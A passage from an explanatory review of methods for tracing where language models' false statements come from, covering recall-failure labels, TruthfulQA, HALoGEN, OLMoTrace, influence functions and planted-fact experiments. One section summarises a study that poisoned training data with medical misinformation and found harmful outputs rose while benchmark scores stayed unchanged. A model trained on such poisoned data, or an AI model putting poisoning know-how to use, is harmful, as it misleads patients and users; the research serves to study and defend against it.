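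HK+ is the more secure label, since six correct answers out of six are unlikely to be chance. But a model that has never read about the Hestvik Line might guess "Bergen" every time because Bergen is a major Norwegian port, and if the office were in Bergen, all six answers would be correct. Repetition shows only that an answer is stable, so the investigator still has to judge whether a plausible guess would have been equally stable.

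### Adding certainty

*HACK* (Simhi et al., 2025) combines this distinction with a measure of how certain the model was of its wrong answer, which gives four categories.

| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Certainty misalignment | Uninformed guess |
| Low certainty | Hesitation | Informed hedging |

They repeated the earlier labelling procedure but replaced the prompt containing false answers with ordinary requests that human raters judged neutral. Models still made errors on 4% to 14% of the questions that they had answered correctly six times. Among questions that two models could both answer, the sets they got wrong overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). An investigator therefore cannot diagnose one model's error by testing another model on the same question.

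The group measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. On average, between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. These confident errors also recurred across different prompts more often than randomly chosen HK+ errors did, which suggests they are not just noise.

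In these results, models were often confidently wrong about facts that they had given correctly six times. This counts against treating confidence as a sign that a model has learned something, true or false, and hesitation as a sign that it lacks the fact. Certainty does not separate the origins of falsehoods either. An uninformed guess, as *HACK* uses the term, may be an inherited error, if the model memorised incorrect information, or a fabrication, if it made up something plausible.

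The group also tested the knowledge labels without rewording the questions, using a technique called *steering*. They recorded the model's internal activations while it gave correct and incorrect answers, calculated the average difference between the two, and added that difference to the activations as the model answered other questions. Steering supplies no information about any particular question, so it should work mainly where the weights already contain the answer. On the trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. This supports the labels better than the earlier check did, although HK+ questions were still the ones on which the model had been close to a correct answer. The successes on HK− questions may be lucky guesses, or facts stored in the weights that the model had not produced in six attempts.

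The researchers produced all of these HK+ errors with prompts designed for that purpose, and they acknowledge that errors in ordinary use may have other triggers. The 4% to 14% is therefore a rate at which certain changes of prompt disrupt recall, not the share of users' false answers that are recall failures.

### Labels read from the text alone

Some researchers assign causes without asking the model anything further. *HART* (Liang, 2026) presents a system that classifies false passages in a model's output by "error mechanism" and retrieves evidence against them. The five mechanisms are entity mismatch, overgeneralisation, reasoning failure, context leakage and "fabrication heuristic".

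To build a dataset, Liang collected long answers from two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used web searches to mark the false passages. A language model then proposed the labels, and people checked and corrected them. None of this required access to the models' weights or training data, or repeating any questions. About 84% of the false passages from each model were labeled "fabrication heuristic", and just under 2% were labeled "reasoning failure".

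Liang then trained a classifier to predict the mechanism from the false passage and the words around it. It was right 83.3% of the time, but always answering "fabrication heuristic" would be right about 84% of the time. The overall accuracy is therefore no evidence that the classifier can distinguish between mechanisms, although Liang takes it as a sign that the classifier reliably identifies them.

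Even a perfect classifier would only reproduce the annotators' judgement, and the annotators could not observe the mechanism behind each falsehood. They could see some signs of it in the text, such as a faulty step in the model's written reasoning or, in some cases, confusion between two people with similar names. But whether a claim is a fabrication depends on the training text, which the annotators did not examine. One could test such labels on a model with published training data by checking how often the supposed fabrications appear in that data.

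The evidence that the system retrieves is more informative. For about 80% of the false passages from Qwen and 75% of those from Mistral, the first document it returned matched evidence that the annotators had chosen, though it searched a collection built from the dataset's own evidence, which is easier than searching the web. Such a document can show that a claim is false and what the truth is. If a model writes that Oasis played their first gig at the Haçienda, a good source will name the Boardwalk instead. But the source cannot show whether the model's weights also contained the correct venue, or whether a fan page in the training text had named the Haçienda. If the model learned the claim from such a page, the error is inherited, even if every annotator would call it a fabrication.

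## Searching training text for the falsehood and for the truth

To tell an inherited error from a fabrication, an investigator with access to the training text can search it for the false claim, such as a fan page's mistake about Oasis's first gig. Searching for the true answer as well shows whether the model had a chance to learn it.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

Researchers studied inherited errors before they had good tools for searching training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that is highly likely given the training text. It contrasts these falsehoods with errors that come from learning too little, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, which is 152,643. A larger model fits the training text better, so it should make fewer errors of the second kind but repeat popular misconceptions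 more often.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health and law. The researchers began with questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception, and discarded those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. This left 437, and they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

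The evidence that models were imitating their training text came from their behaviour. Lin and colleagues had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so odd wording might have caused the errors. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form, and larger models did better on these. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family not used to select the questions, also became less truthful with size. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors. But these results describe the questions as a whole and cannot establish that a model copied any particular answer.

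The trend with size has since disappeared. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, the most capable models now often score highest. Scores seem to rise with size even among models without post-training, although post-training also helps substantially. A larger model may learn that the mirror story is a superstition, since the training text contains both the story and debunkings of it.

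Scores on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA are hard to interpret because an answer's style can reveal whether it is true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original version without using the questions. The benchmark's creators found little sign that models used such clues, but released a new version that pairs one true answer with one false one. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a classifier using six features of style still scores 68.9% on these pairs, where chance is 50%. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some models may also have trained on the questions, since *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data.

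### HALoGEN's three types

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, searched training text for falsehoods that models had produced. They collected about 150,000 outputs from 14 models, split them into small claims and checked each claim automatically. They count a claim as a hallucination if it conflicts with established knowledge or if the supplied text does not support it. The models, which include GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 7B, date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind those of late 2026, so the method is of more lasting interest than the hallucination rates.

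They sort hallucinations into three types:

- **Type A**: the training text contained the correct fact.
- **Type B**: the training text contained the false claim, or contained a statement that becomes false out of context.
- **Type C**: the training text contained neither.

A hallucination can be both Type A and Type B, for example when news articles correctly give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii but conspiracy websites put it in Kenya.

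These types do not match the four origins. Type A tells us that the true answer was available in the training text, but not where the false one came from. If the text contained the truth but not the falsehood, the model still made up the false content or inferred it wrongly. Nor does Type A show that the model failed to recall the fact, because training may never have stored it in the weights. Hu and colleagues cite work suggesting that false continuations can become more probable than true ones when the correct fact is rare or the text expresses it inconsistently. Type B includes inherited errors, but it would also include outdated statements. Type C is the closest to fabrication.

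The largest search for false content concerned software. Ravichander and colleagues asked models to solve Python problems taken from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. They looked up each package that the code imported in the Python Package Index, a public catalogue, and counted any name not listed there as a hallucination. They then searched a body of training text for the names that eight of the models had invented, and treated a match as Type B.

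| Model | Text searched | Invented names found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 | 43% |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 | 45% |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 | 52% |

Within each Llama generation, the share rises with model size. This would follow from Lin and colleagues' reasoning if larger models make fewer errors of other kinds, but the counts are too small to establish a trend.

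For two other tasks, they searched for the truth as well as the falsehood.

| Task | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' education | The text includes a Wikipedia article that gives the right college. | The senator's name appears with the wrong college, and a sample of ten documents supports the false claim. | The name appears with neither college. |
| Impossible meetings | Each person's dates of birth and death appear in a document that names them. | One document names both people. | The dates of at least one person do not appear with the name. |

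The senator prompts asked whether anyone had represented a certain state in the US Senate and attended a certain college. The true answer was always no. Models that answered yes had to name someone, so they falsely claimed that a senator had attended the college. For the Llama models, the senator's correct college was commonly in the text searched, which made these errors Type A. But the prompt required a yes or no before the name, and after "yes" a model could stay consistent only by making a false claim. The error may therefore have started with the first word, and the search cannot show whether it did.

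In the meeting prompts, Ravichander and colleagues asked models about a "famous meeting" between two people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. They took 100 false accounts from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Any document naming both people would have counted as Type B, so this is good evidence that the models did not copy the meetings, at least for OLMo, whose actual training text they searched. The rule for Type A fits less well because dates of birth and death do not state that two people never met. A model has to infer it, and failing to do so is closer to misreasoning. The false premise also came from the user's question.

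Training text also explains few errors in summaries of news articles. Of 100 unsupported statements by the better models, 83 came from misreading the supplied article and 17 added outside facts. In a further sample from OLMo, the researchers checked ten relevant training documents for each added fact they could search for, and found no source for any of these facts.

### Weighing the package matches

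OLMo was the only one of the eight models whose developer had disclosed its training data. Ravichander and colleagues used C4, a collection of web pages, as a possible source for the Llama models and OpenWebText for the GPT models. A substitute can mislead because a name may appear in it but not in the real training text, or the reverse. Newer models present the same difficulty because major developers keep their training data secret, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) also describes.

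Some of the matches are also weak evidence of where the model got the name. The invented names include `my_class`, `your_module` and `your_project_directory`, which programmers often use as placeholders in examples. A model that writes one of these may be writing it for the user to replace, and names this common can be found somewhere in billions of web pages whether or not the model got them there.

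Other names were not really false. Ravichander and colleagues examined matching documents for five names from each model and found that some belonged to packages that the index lists under another name. `win32com`, for instance, is a working part of `pywin32`. Other names referred to a file in the programmer's own project, to a class or function within another package, or to something in a program not written in Python. The Type B label covers all of these cases, as well as packages that had been deprecated, where the error is closer to stale knowledge than to an inherited error.

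Ravichander and colleagues also report no base rate, which would be how often equally plausible names that the model never produced appear in the training text. Without it, the 38% to 72% range cannot serve as an estimate of how many invented packages are inherited errors. If 60 of 100 invented names appear in the text, but so do 55 of 100 names the model never produced, the match rate is hardly better than chance. If only five of those other names appear, the text probably supplied many of the invented ones.

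Finding the matching document doesn't show whether the model would have produced the same name without it. Influence estimates and experiments with planted facts address that question. A failed search is inconclusive too, as Ravichander and colleagues point out, because a text can imply a claim without stating it. For example, a page that lists a senator among the guests at a college's class reunion could lead a model to say wrongly that the senator studied there, but a search for documents that state the false claim might miss that page.

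### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

An unusual phrase is much easier to trace than a common one. In 2022, a Russian chemist noticed "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on wastewater. The term is nonsense, and one journal later corrected it to "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes how Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, found the phrase in several other papers, mostly with authors from Iran. Magazinov suggested that it came from a two-column article published in 1959, in which "vegetative" in the left column stood directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that ignored the gap would have joined them. An AI model might then have learned the phrase and produced it in text that researchers used in their papers.

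Retraction Watch's follow-up, *Was nonsense 'vegetative electron microscopy' phrase a Farsi typo?* (2025), reported that the phrase might come from a typing error instead of AI. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. This explanation fits the earliest Iranian examples better, since two papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 was released.

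Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". They gave models passages from two 1950s papers with the scanning fault and observed how the models continued them. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers then compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl among GPT-3's sources.

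The case for an inherited error is strong because the phrase is so unlikely. Many models might invent `my_class` independently, but few would produce "vegetative electron microscopy" unless it was in their training text. The evidence that Common Crawl was the source is weaker, because it comes from comparing models rather than finding the document from which GPT-3 learned the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues note that most researchers lack the computing power to work with a collection of that size. GPT-3 also had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it might have memorised a phrase that was in the training text of both models but that GPT-2 did not retain.

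It is also unclear where GPT-3 learned the phrase. Its training text could have contained the faulty scans, the two Iranian papers, or both. If it contained both, removing the scans might not have changed the output. In each case, an investigator can classify the error as inherited without knowing which document it came from. But the method depended on someone having already noticed the phrase, and most false statements look far more ordinary.

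### Matching outputs to a published corpus

When a developer publishes all of a model's training data, anyone can search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds exact matches between the output of an OLMo model and its training text. For the largest of the three models it supports, that text comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data used in post-training. The tool works in five steps:

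1. It finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training text. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To measure this, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a stretch, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest values. It keeps the lowest 5 for every 100 tokens of output.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
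4. It merges overlapping stretches, and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the user's question and the whole output.

The search is fast because the tool's index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Looking up a passage finds where it would fall in that order, and the longest match is always next to that spot. For outputs averaging 458 tokens, the tool took about 4.5 seconds to find the matches and fetch the documents.

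In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace highlighted the words and displayed training documents that contained them, often with the address of the original web page. A user can then judge whether the page is reliable and whether the words mean the same thing in context. For a false statement, OLMoTrace could find a likely source within seconds. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true.

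The highlighting can suggest a closer match than there is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example about the singer Celine Dion in which one matching stretch ends "when she won the 1988" and another begins "Eurovision Song Contest". Dion did win that contest, but the matches do not show that any document says so, because the first could come from a page about a different prize. A false claim could also be made up entirely of matching stretches from accurate documents, so a finding of inherited error requires a single document that contains the whole claim.

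Exact matching also misses sources that use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed variable and function names. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name broke the passage into shorter pieces, which many unrelated documents also contained. A misconception that circulates in hundreds of wordings would probably be hard to trace for the same reason.

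A model can learn falsehoods in training that are not in any published dataset, because it wrote them itself. In one form of post-training, the model writes many practice answers, and the training algorithm reinforces those that reach the correct result. These answers can still contain false claims, which training may reinforce too. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tests this by extracting false claims from practice answers and turning them into multiple-choice questions for the model. As the title indicates, models do memorise such claims. Such a falsehood begins as a fabrication and becomes something close to an inherited error, but a search of the pretraining text would find no source for it.

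## Influence estimates and experiments with planted facts

Training-data attribution goes beyond the text searches of HALoGEN and OLMoTrace by estimating whether a model would have given the same output without a particular document. The most direct method is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the two models. Retraining for every document would take far too much computation, so researchers either estimate the effect of removal from a single trained model or plant documents themselves, which lets them know the source in advance.

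### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how the loss on a chosen output would change if one training document counted slightly more or less. Koh and Liang adapted the idea from robust statistics to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives a full derivation.

The loss L(z) on a document z is low when the model gives the text a high probability. The *gradient* ∇L(z) lists how much that loss would change with a small increase in each of the model's weights. The aim of training is to find the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training documents. The query q combines a question with the answer under investigation, such as the claim that the Hestvik Line has its head office in Bergen.

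1. Count one document z slightly more, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε · L(z). Setting ε to −1/n removes the document.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the average gradient over all documents plus ε · ∇L(z) equals 0.
3. This stays true as ε changes. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z). H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights move.
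4. The chain rule converts the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on the query: dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).
5. Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing the document:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

If the result is positive, removing the document would make the answer less probable, so the document supported it.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight and predicts that number, and the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the number in a document. Nine documents contain 0 and one contains 10, so the trained weight is their average, 1. The query is the answer 10. The gradients for the query and the tenth document are both 1 − 10 = −9, and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives 81/10 = 8.1. Retraining without the tenth document would move the weight to 0 and raise the loss on the query from 40.5 to 50, an increase of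 9.5. With 99 documents that contain 0, the estimate is closer, at 0.98 compared with a true increase of 0.995, because removing one document in a hundred changes the weight less.

Large models fit the assumptions less well. The derivation requires weights at a true minimum, but developers usually stop training before reaching one. Retraining also gives a slightly different model each time, and this random variation can hide the effect of one document.

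Even an exact influence score may not show what caused an answer. When the answer is overdetermined, as when forty web pages all put the Hestvik Line in Bergen, each page may have almost no influence on its own although the forty together caused the answer. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not justify a conclusion about another.

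### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, it has 64 billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. Storing a full gradient for each document is also impractical. Most methods therefore compress the gradients by *random projection*, which roughly preserves how similar they are, and then replace the Hessian with something simpler.

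- **Gradient similarity** leaves the Hessian out and compares the gradients directly. TracIn, a related method, adds up such comparisons over several stages of training.
- **TRAK and TrackStar** estimate the Hessian from how the compressed gradients vary together. TrackStar also plays down whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.
- **K-FAC and EK-FAC** approximate the Hessian one layer at a time, using products of smaller matrices.

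Many versions also scale all gradients to the same length. Without this step, long and irrelevant documents often rank highest.

### Whether influential documents state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar and applied it to an entire pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages from C4, then used it to search for the passages behind 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

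The researchers compared TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query, and gives rare words more weight. Gecko compares numerical representations of the meaning of the query and each document. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table shows the results for the ten highest-ranked passages.

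| Method | Facts for which a top-ten passage states the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Thus, the passages that most increased the probability of an answer often did not state it. In a smaller search, limited to Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

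Many of TrackStar's passages contained only part of the fact. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a professor whose first name is Alemayehu. A model may associate the name with Ethiopia and guess the capital. When the question was about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave the writer's birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics that ranked first for the question of which city Cadillac was founded in.

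The extra training step favours TrackStar, because comparing gradients approximately predicts the effect of one such step. The step also measures what a passage can still add, which may differ from what it contributed originally. Once a model predicts a fact with high confidence, another page stating it hardly changes the weights, even if the model learned the fact from such pages. Chang and colleagues suspect that this affects very common facts.

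Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 of the model's answers that were marked wrong. For 28.5% of these, at least one of the ten passages stated the model's answer, but many of those answers were true. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset listed "comedian". Most of the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, and they conclude that the model was often guessing from partial information. When it gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages was a web page that repeated variants of "this entry is only available in English".

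This suggests that few of the wrong answers were inherited errors. But TrackStar found a passage stating the correct answer for only about half of the facts, while BM25 found one for 84.5%, so TrackStar probably also missed some passages stating wrong answers. Searching for the wrong answers with BM25 would have been a stronger test.

### Removing the text behind a fact

Two years later, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence estimates by retraining. They trained a small model with GPT-2's design on Wikipedia and asked it multiple-choice questions about 3,221 facts. Each fact involved two things, such as Warsaw and Poland, that were mentioned together in Wikipedia at least ten times. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the correct answer first in three different wordings.

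They then trained a second model without the sentences that named both things. They also removed sentences naming only one of them, unless that name appeared at least 30,000 times. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The first model had learned about 660 of the facts, and the second failed on 261 of these but still got about 400 right. The second model also got some facts right that the first had missed, perhaps because it had fewer wrong answers to choose from. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, it could choose "Prague" for the Czech Republic.

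The filter may have missed relevant sentences that used other names for the same things. The model may also have guessed from related information, which is easier with a list of options. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea, that models learn facts from documents that mention both things together. They edited pretraining documents and repeated part of the training. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Nadkarni's team found these joint mentions did not fully explain what models learned.

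For the facts that did depend on the removed text, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten sentences with the highest K-FAC scores. Only 19% named both things, and 66% named just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name more weight in a short text. But sentences with one name may have contributed to the answer, since the researchers had removed many of them too.

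The 2024 finding therefore still holds in these small models. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact in larger models and after longer training, so the gap may be narrower in the largest models. It was still present in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

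### Repeated facts and distracting documents

When researchers plant invented facts in training data, they know which documents an attribution method should find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of invented fact: made-up functions that each always return the same made-up value, and arbitrary rules, such as that stalled vehicles go to a certain queue. They varied the number of documents stating each fact from 1 to 50, wording each one differently. For the functions, they also tested the effect of adding distractors, documents phrased like the test question but about an irrelevant function.

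Each method ranked all the training documents. If 50 documents stated a fact, the method's score was the share of them in its top 50. On the functions, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. The other gradient-based methods never exceeded 0.35, and on the rules no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had unique names and the rules had distinctive words.

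Yu and colleagues traced the failures to how the methods score a document. The methods average over all of its tokens, but the evidence usually lies in a few. The usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives a token, also gives little weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. Its gradient is (1 − p) times that of an alternative, *negative log-odds*, −log[p/(1 − p)], so it is a hundredth as large at p = 0.99 and four fifths as large at p = 0.2. When a model has learned a fact well, the words that state it therefore count for less than unpredictable filler.

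Gradient similarity scored 0.01 in one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the score to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average scores by 35 to 72 percentage points.

They also tested the new loss on an existing set of real-world facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 8% with the usual scoring and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the reduction rose from 30% to 46% with both changes. This is better evidence than a ranking because it shows that the model depended on the documents.

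The effect of repetition is worrying for the study of inherited errors, since a popular misconception may appear on thousands of pages. However, the scores require a method to find all 50 documents, and an investigator looking for an inherited error does not need to find every document that contains it.

### Invented encyclopedia articles

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued the pretraining of nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 3,537 encyclopedia articles about made-up people, places and events, and on rewritten versions of those articles. They asked five questions about each article, either plainly or in one of four disguised forms, and measured how often a method placed a correct source among its top ten documents.

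To make the task harder, they created "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts needed for the answers. They compared eleven existing search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines text similarity with the model's internal activations. ScoringModel is a small network trained on examples of answers and their sources. The table shows percentages averaged over the nine models, using the best existing method for each model and form of question.

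| Form of question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Key words replaced with unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

Even the best method missed the source of most answers to indirect questions. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer, and they did not check by retraining any model with an article removed. Their rule for deciding which source is correct also suits true answers better than false ones. The models apparently trained on the anti-documents too, so a model might repeat an altered fact from one of them. The benchmark would then count that anti-document as a wrong choice, even though it was the real source of the error.

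### Provenance tags

Developers can also build attribution into training. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on five datasets, including medical advice, facts about invented authors, and TruthfulQA. Each training example had an ordinary question-and-answer version and a second version with a special marker at the start of the question and a tag naming the dataset after the answer. After training, a developer could add the marker to any question and get a tag along with the answer.

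The tags from Llama-3-8B identified the correct dataset for 95.9% of new questions, averaged over the five datasets. Among methods that matched the model's answers to the training text, BM25 scored 58.0%, SBERT (which compares meanings) 90.9%, and ROUGE-L (which looks for shared sequences of words) 94.4%. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier did slightly better than the tags, at 98.0%. The results for Qwen-3-8B were similar.

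The classifier had no access to the larger model's weights, so the datasets must differ enough for the text alone to reveal where an example belongs. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the tags reflect how the model learned an answer. Mo and colleagues respond with a test in which the answers are single letters. The tags remained accurate while the matching methods failed, but the model had also read the question, which may be enough to identify the dataset. A better test would put the same claim in two datasets, remove it from each in turn, and check whether the tags match how much the model depends on each dataset.

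A correct tag would also not show how a falsehood arose. If a model invents a prize for one of the fictional authors, the tag may correctly name the dataset about those authors, even though that dataset never mentions the prize. The method works only for models trained with tags from the start, and Mo and colleagues note that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

### Planted medical falsehoods

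The most direct test of inherited error is to add falsehoods to training text and compare the resulting model with one trained without them. Alber and colleagues (2025) did this with medical misinformation in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens and 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens, all from scratch. For the smaller models, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text.

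The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that even 0.001% misinformation in the training text raised harmful completions by 4.8% but left scores on standard tests unchanged.

Because the researchers controlled the training text, they could attribute the increase to the planted articles. However, an overall rate does not show which individual statements depend on those articles.

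Some of the additional errors may not be inherited. Ars Technica's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* (2025) quotes the researchers' finding that models trained on the larger amounts of misinformation also produced more harmful content about medical topics that the false articles had not targeted. If no article stated those claims, the model did not inherit them, even though training on the misinformation caused it to produce them. It may have made them up in the style of the planted text or inferred them from false premises.

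### From planted facts to natural text

Results from fine-tuning on planted facts only partly carry over to natural text. A method that cannot find the source of an invented fact among 1,500 documents is unlikely to do better among hundreds of millions. But success on planted facts does not predict success on natural text, because there are more candidate documents there and a fact rarely has only one source.

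Chang and colleagues measured how TRAK performs with more candidates. The score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first document that states the fact. TRAK scored 0.401 when each fact had 300 alternatives, but 0.001 when they searched 19.6 million sentences. TrackStar scored 0.365 on the larger set, so part of TRAK's drop was due to choices that they could improve.

A more basic problem is that planted and real facts can differ in how many sources they have. A model can learn what an invented function returns only from the planted documents, so removing them removes the fact. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the obvious sources of real facts, more than half of the facts survived. The model's answers about those facts may depend on many weak associations, in which case even an accurately ranked list of ten documents would be misleading. Timing also matters, because the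 model learns planted facts during fine-tuning, at the end of training, while it may learn a common fact early in pretraining and show little trace of it in the final gradients.

Yu and colleagues' explanation for the failures may apply more widely. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the causes of toxic language in a small model pretrained on web text. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while suppressing the influence of selected tokens during pretraining reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10. Here too, scores for whole documents had obscured the relevant passages. However, toxicity is a general tendency and may be easier to trace than a single false claim.

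None of the planted-fact benchmarks tests whether a method can detect that an answer has no source. A ranking always puts some document first, even when the model has made the answer up, so an investigator needs to know how high the scores go in such cases. Researchers could measure this by inventing 1,000 facts, training a model on 500 of them and asking about all 1,000. The scores for false answers about the other 500 would show how high scores go when no document is the source.

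## Measurements inside the network

Influence estimates trace an answer back to the training text. Someone who has a model's weights can instead examine the computation that produced the answer, even if the training text is secret. This can help identify an error's origin, because answers recalled from the weights often leave different traces in the network from answers made up on the spot. However, some false answers leave much the same traces as true ones.

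### How a model recalls a fact

A language model processes text through a stack of *layers*. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, and every layer adds something to each list:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

*Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, while *feed-forward networks* work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called *logits*, determine how probable each token is to come next.

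Only attention moves information between tokens, so researchers can test whether an answer depends on a particular route by blocking attention along it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which give a *subject* (Beats Music) and a *relation* (ownership) and leave the model to supply the *attribute* (Apple). They used about 1,200 sentences that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

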